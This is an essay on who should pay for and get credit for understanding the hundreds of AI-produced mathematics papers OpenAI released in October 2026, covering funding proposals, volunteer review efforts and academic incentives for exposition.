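On 15 October 2026, nine days after OpenAI released its 722 papers, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians cope with the rapid rise of AI. $5 million of this came from OpenAI, according to Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026). The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer calculated that OpenAI's share comes to about $7,000 per paper, or perhaps seven days of an expert's time at consultants' rates.

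At those rates, 200 hours of study cost about $25,000. Understanding all 372 problems in the release would cost about $9.3 million, so $15 million in cash could in principle cover it. But Torres (2026) reports in *No. 031* that the companies are contributing tools and computing as well as money, and that the initiative also pays for workshops on standards for evaluating AI. Future releases will probably be larger. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result costs roughly $100 to $1,000 to produce, so understanding one costs between 25 and 250 times as much as producing it. Understanding 10 million results would cost $250 billion.

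Several mathematicians think the producers should do this work, or should not have created the need for it. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, writes that anyone who proves a theorem owes the field an explanation, including which steps needed new ideas and which were already known. She objects that OpenAI spread 372 results over 719 documents. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, uses a programmers' term for the work that a quick solution leaves for later. The Association for Human Mathematics writes in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

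I think they are right that companies should pay, since a company that announces a theorem gets the publicity and leaves others with most of the work. But companies shouldn't choose which results experts study, because they would prefer explanations of their most famous results and would benefit if a random sample turned up no problems. Torres is similarly concerned that, in the Simons initiative, the companies supplying the tools also help fund the standards meant to govern them. For each result it releases, a company could instead pay a fee into a fund that independent experts control. Paying people to understand one result in twenty would require a fee of about $1,250 per result, which is more than each result cost to produce. A fee that high might also lead the company to release fewer results.

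Public and charitable funders could also pay, and Heidari and Mohseni want them to support work that explains, replicates and teaches AI-found results. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*, which has made 29 grants so far, instead aims to increase the pace and impact of mathematical discovery. Helping people understand results could increase their impact, but a faster pace adds to the number of results they have yet to understand.

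Volunteers have already started checking and improving machine-produced papers without waiting for funding. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invite everyone from students to professors to improve OpenAI's papers, which they say can be hard to understand and can lack citations. MathHelm (2026) is a forum for discussing AI-generated papers. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a site where mathematicians can examine, correct and eventually validate such results. Volunteers will mostly work on what interests them, which is a reasonable way to find results that people enjoy learning. But a dull result that hundreds of other results depend on may have to wait for someone whose job is to explain it.

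### Credit for explaining

Explaining other people's results has rarely been a good way to build a career in mathematics, even if somebody pays for the hours. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, writes that under the profession's unwritten rules "expository work counts negative" and the best jobs go to those who proved the hardest theorems. He quotes the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds". Tao adds that refereeing is mostly unpaid, largely uncredited and less prestigious than proving theorems. Collas (2026) writes that the journey towards shared understanding has "never had a price our institution knew how to pay".

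Giving credit to whoever claims a result first can even prevent others from explaining it. After leaving academia to found a startup, Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk. He hoped a young mathematician would write it up, but later realised that claiming the result had removed the incentive for anyone else to do so. OpenAI may have removed the same incentive for hundreds of possible papers when it claimed hundreds of results in a day. A young mathematician who spends 200 hours explaining one of those results can't spend them on a theorem of her own, and $25,000 is poor compensation if she misses out on a permanent job as a result.

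Tao wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first and more on exposition, refereeing and working results into textbooks. Heidari and Mohseni want universities to judge researchers on a few chosen works, partly by how clear those works are, and to give more credit for review articles, textbooks and teaching. AI may push committees in this direction anyway. If a machine can produce a theorem for a few hundred dollars, committees learn less about a researcher from a new theorem, but they can still learn a good deal from how well the researcher explains it under questioning.

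Journals could help by giving lasting credit to the first person who publishes a clear account of an unexplained theorem and defends it before experts. Mathematicians might then compete to explain proofs as they have competed to find them, although competition would also tempt some to publish before they understood the argument.
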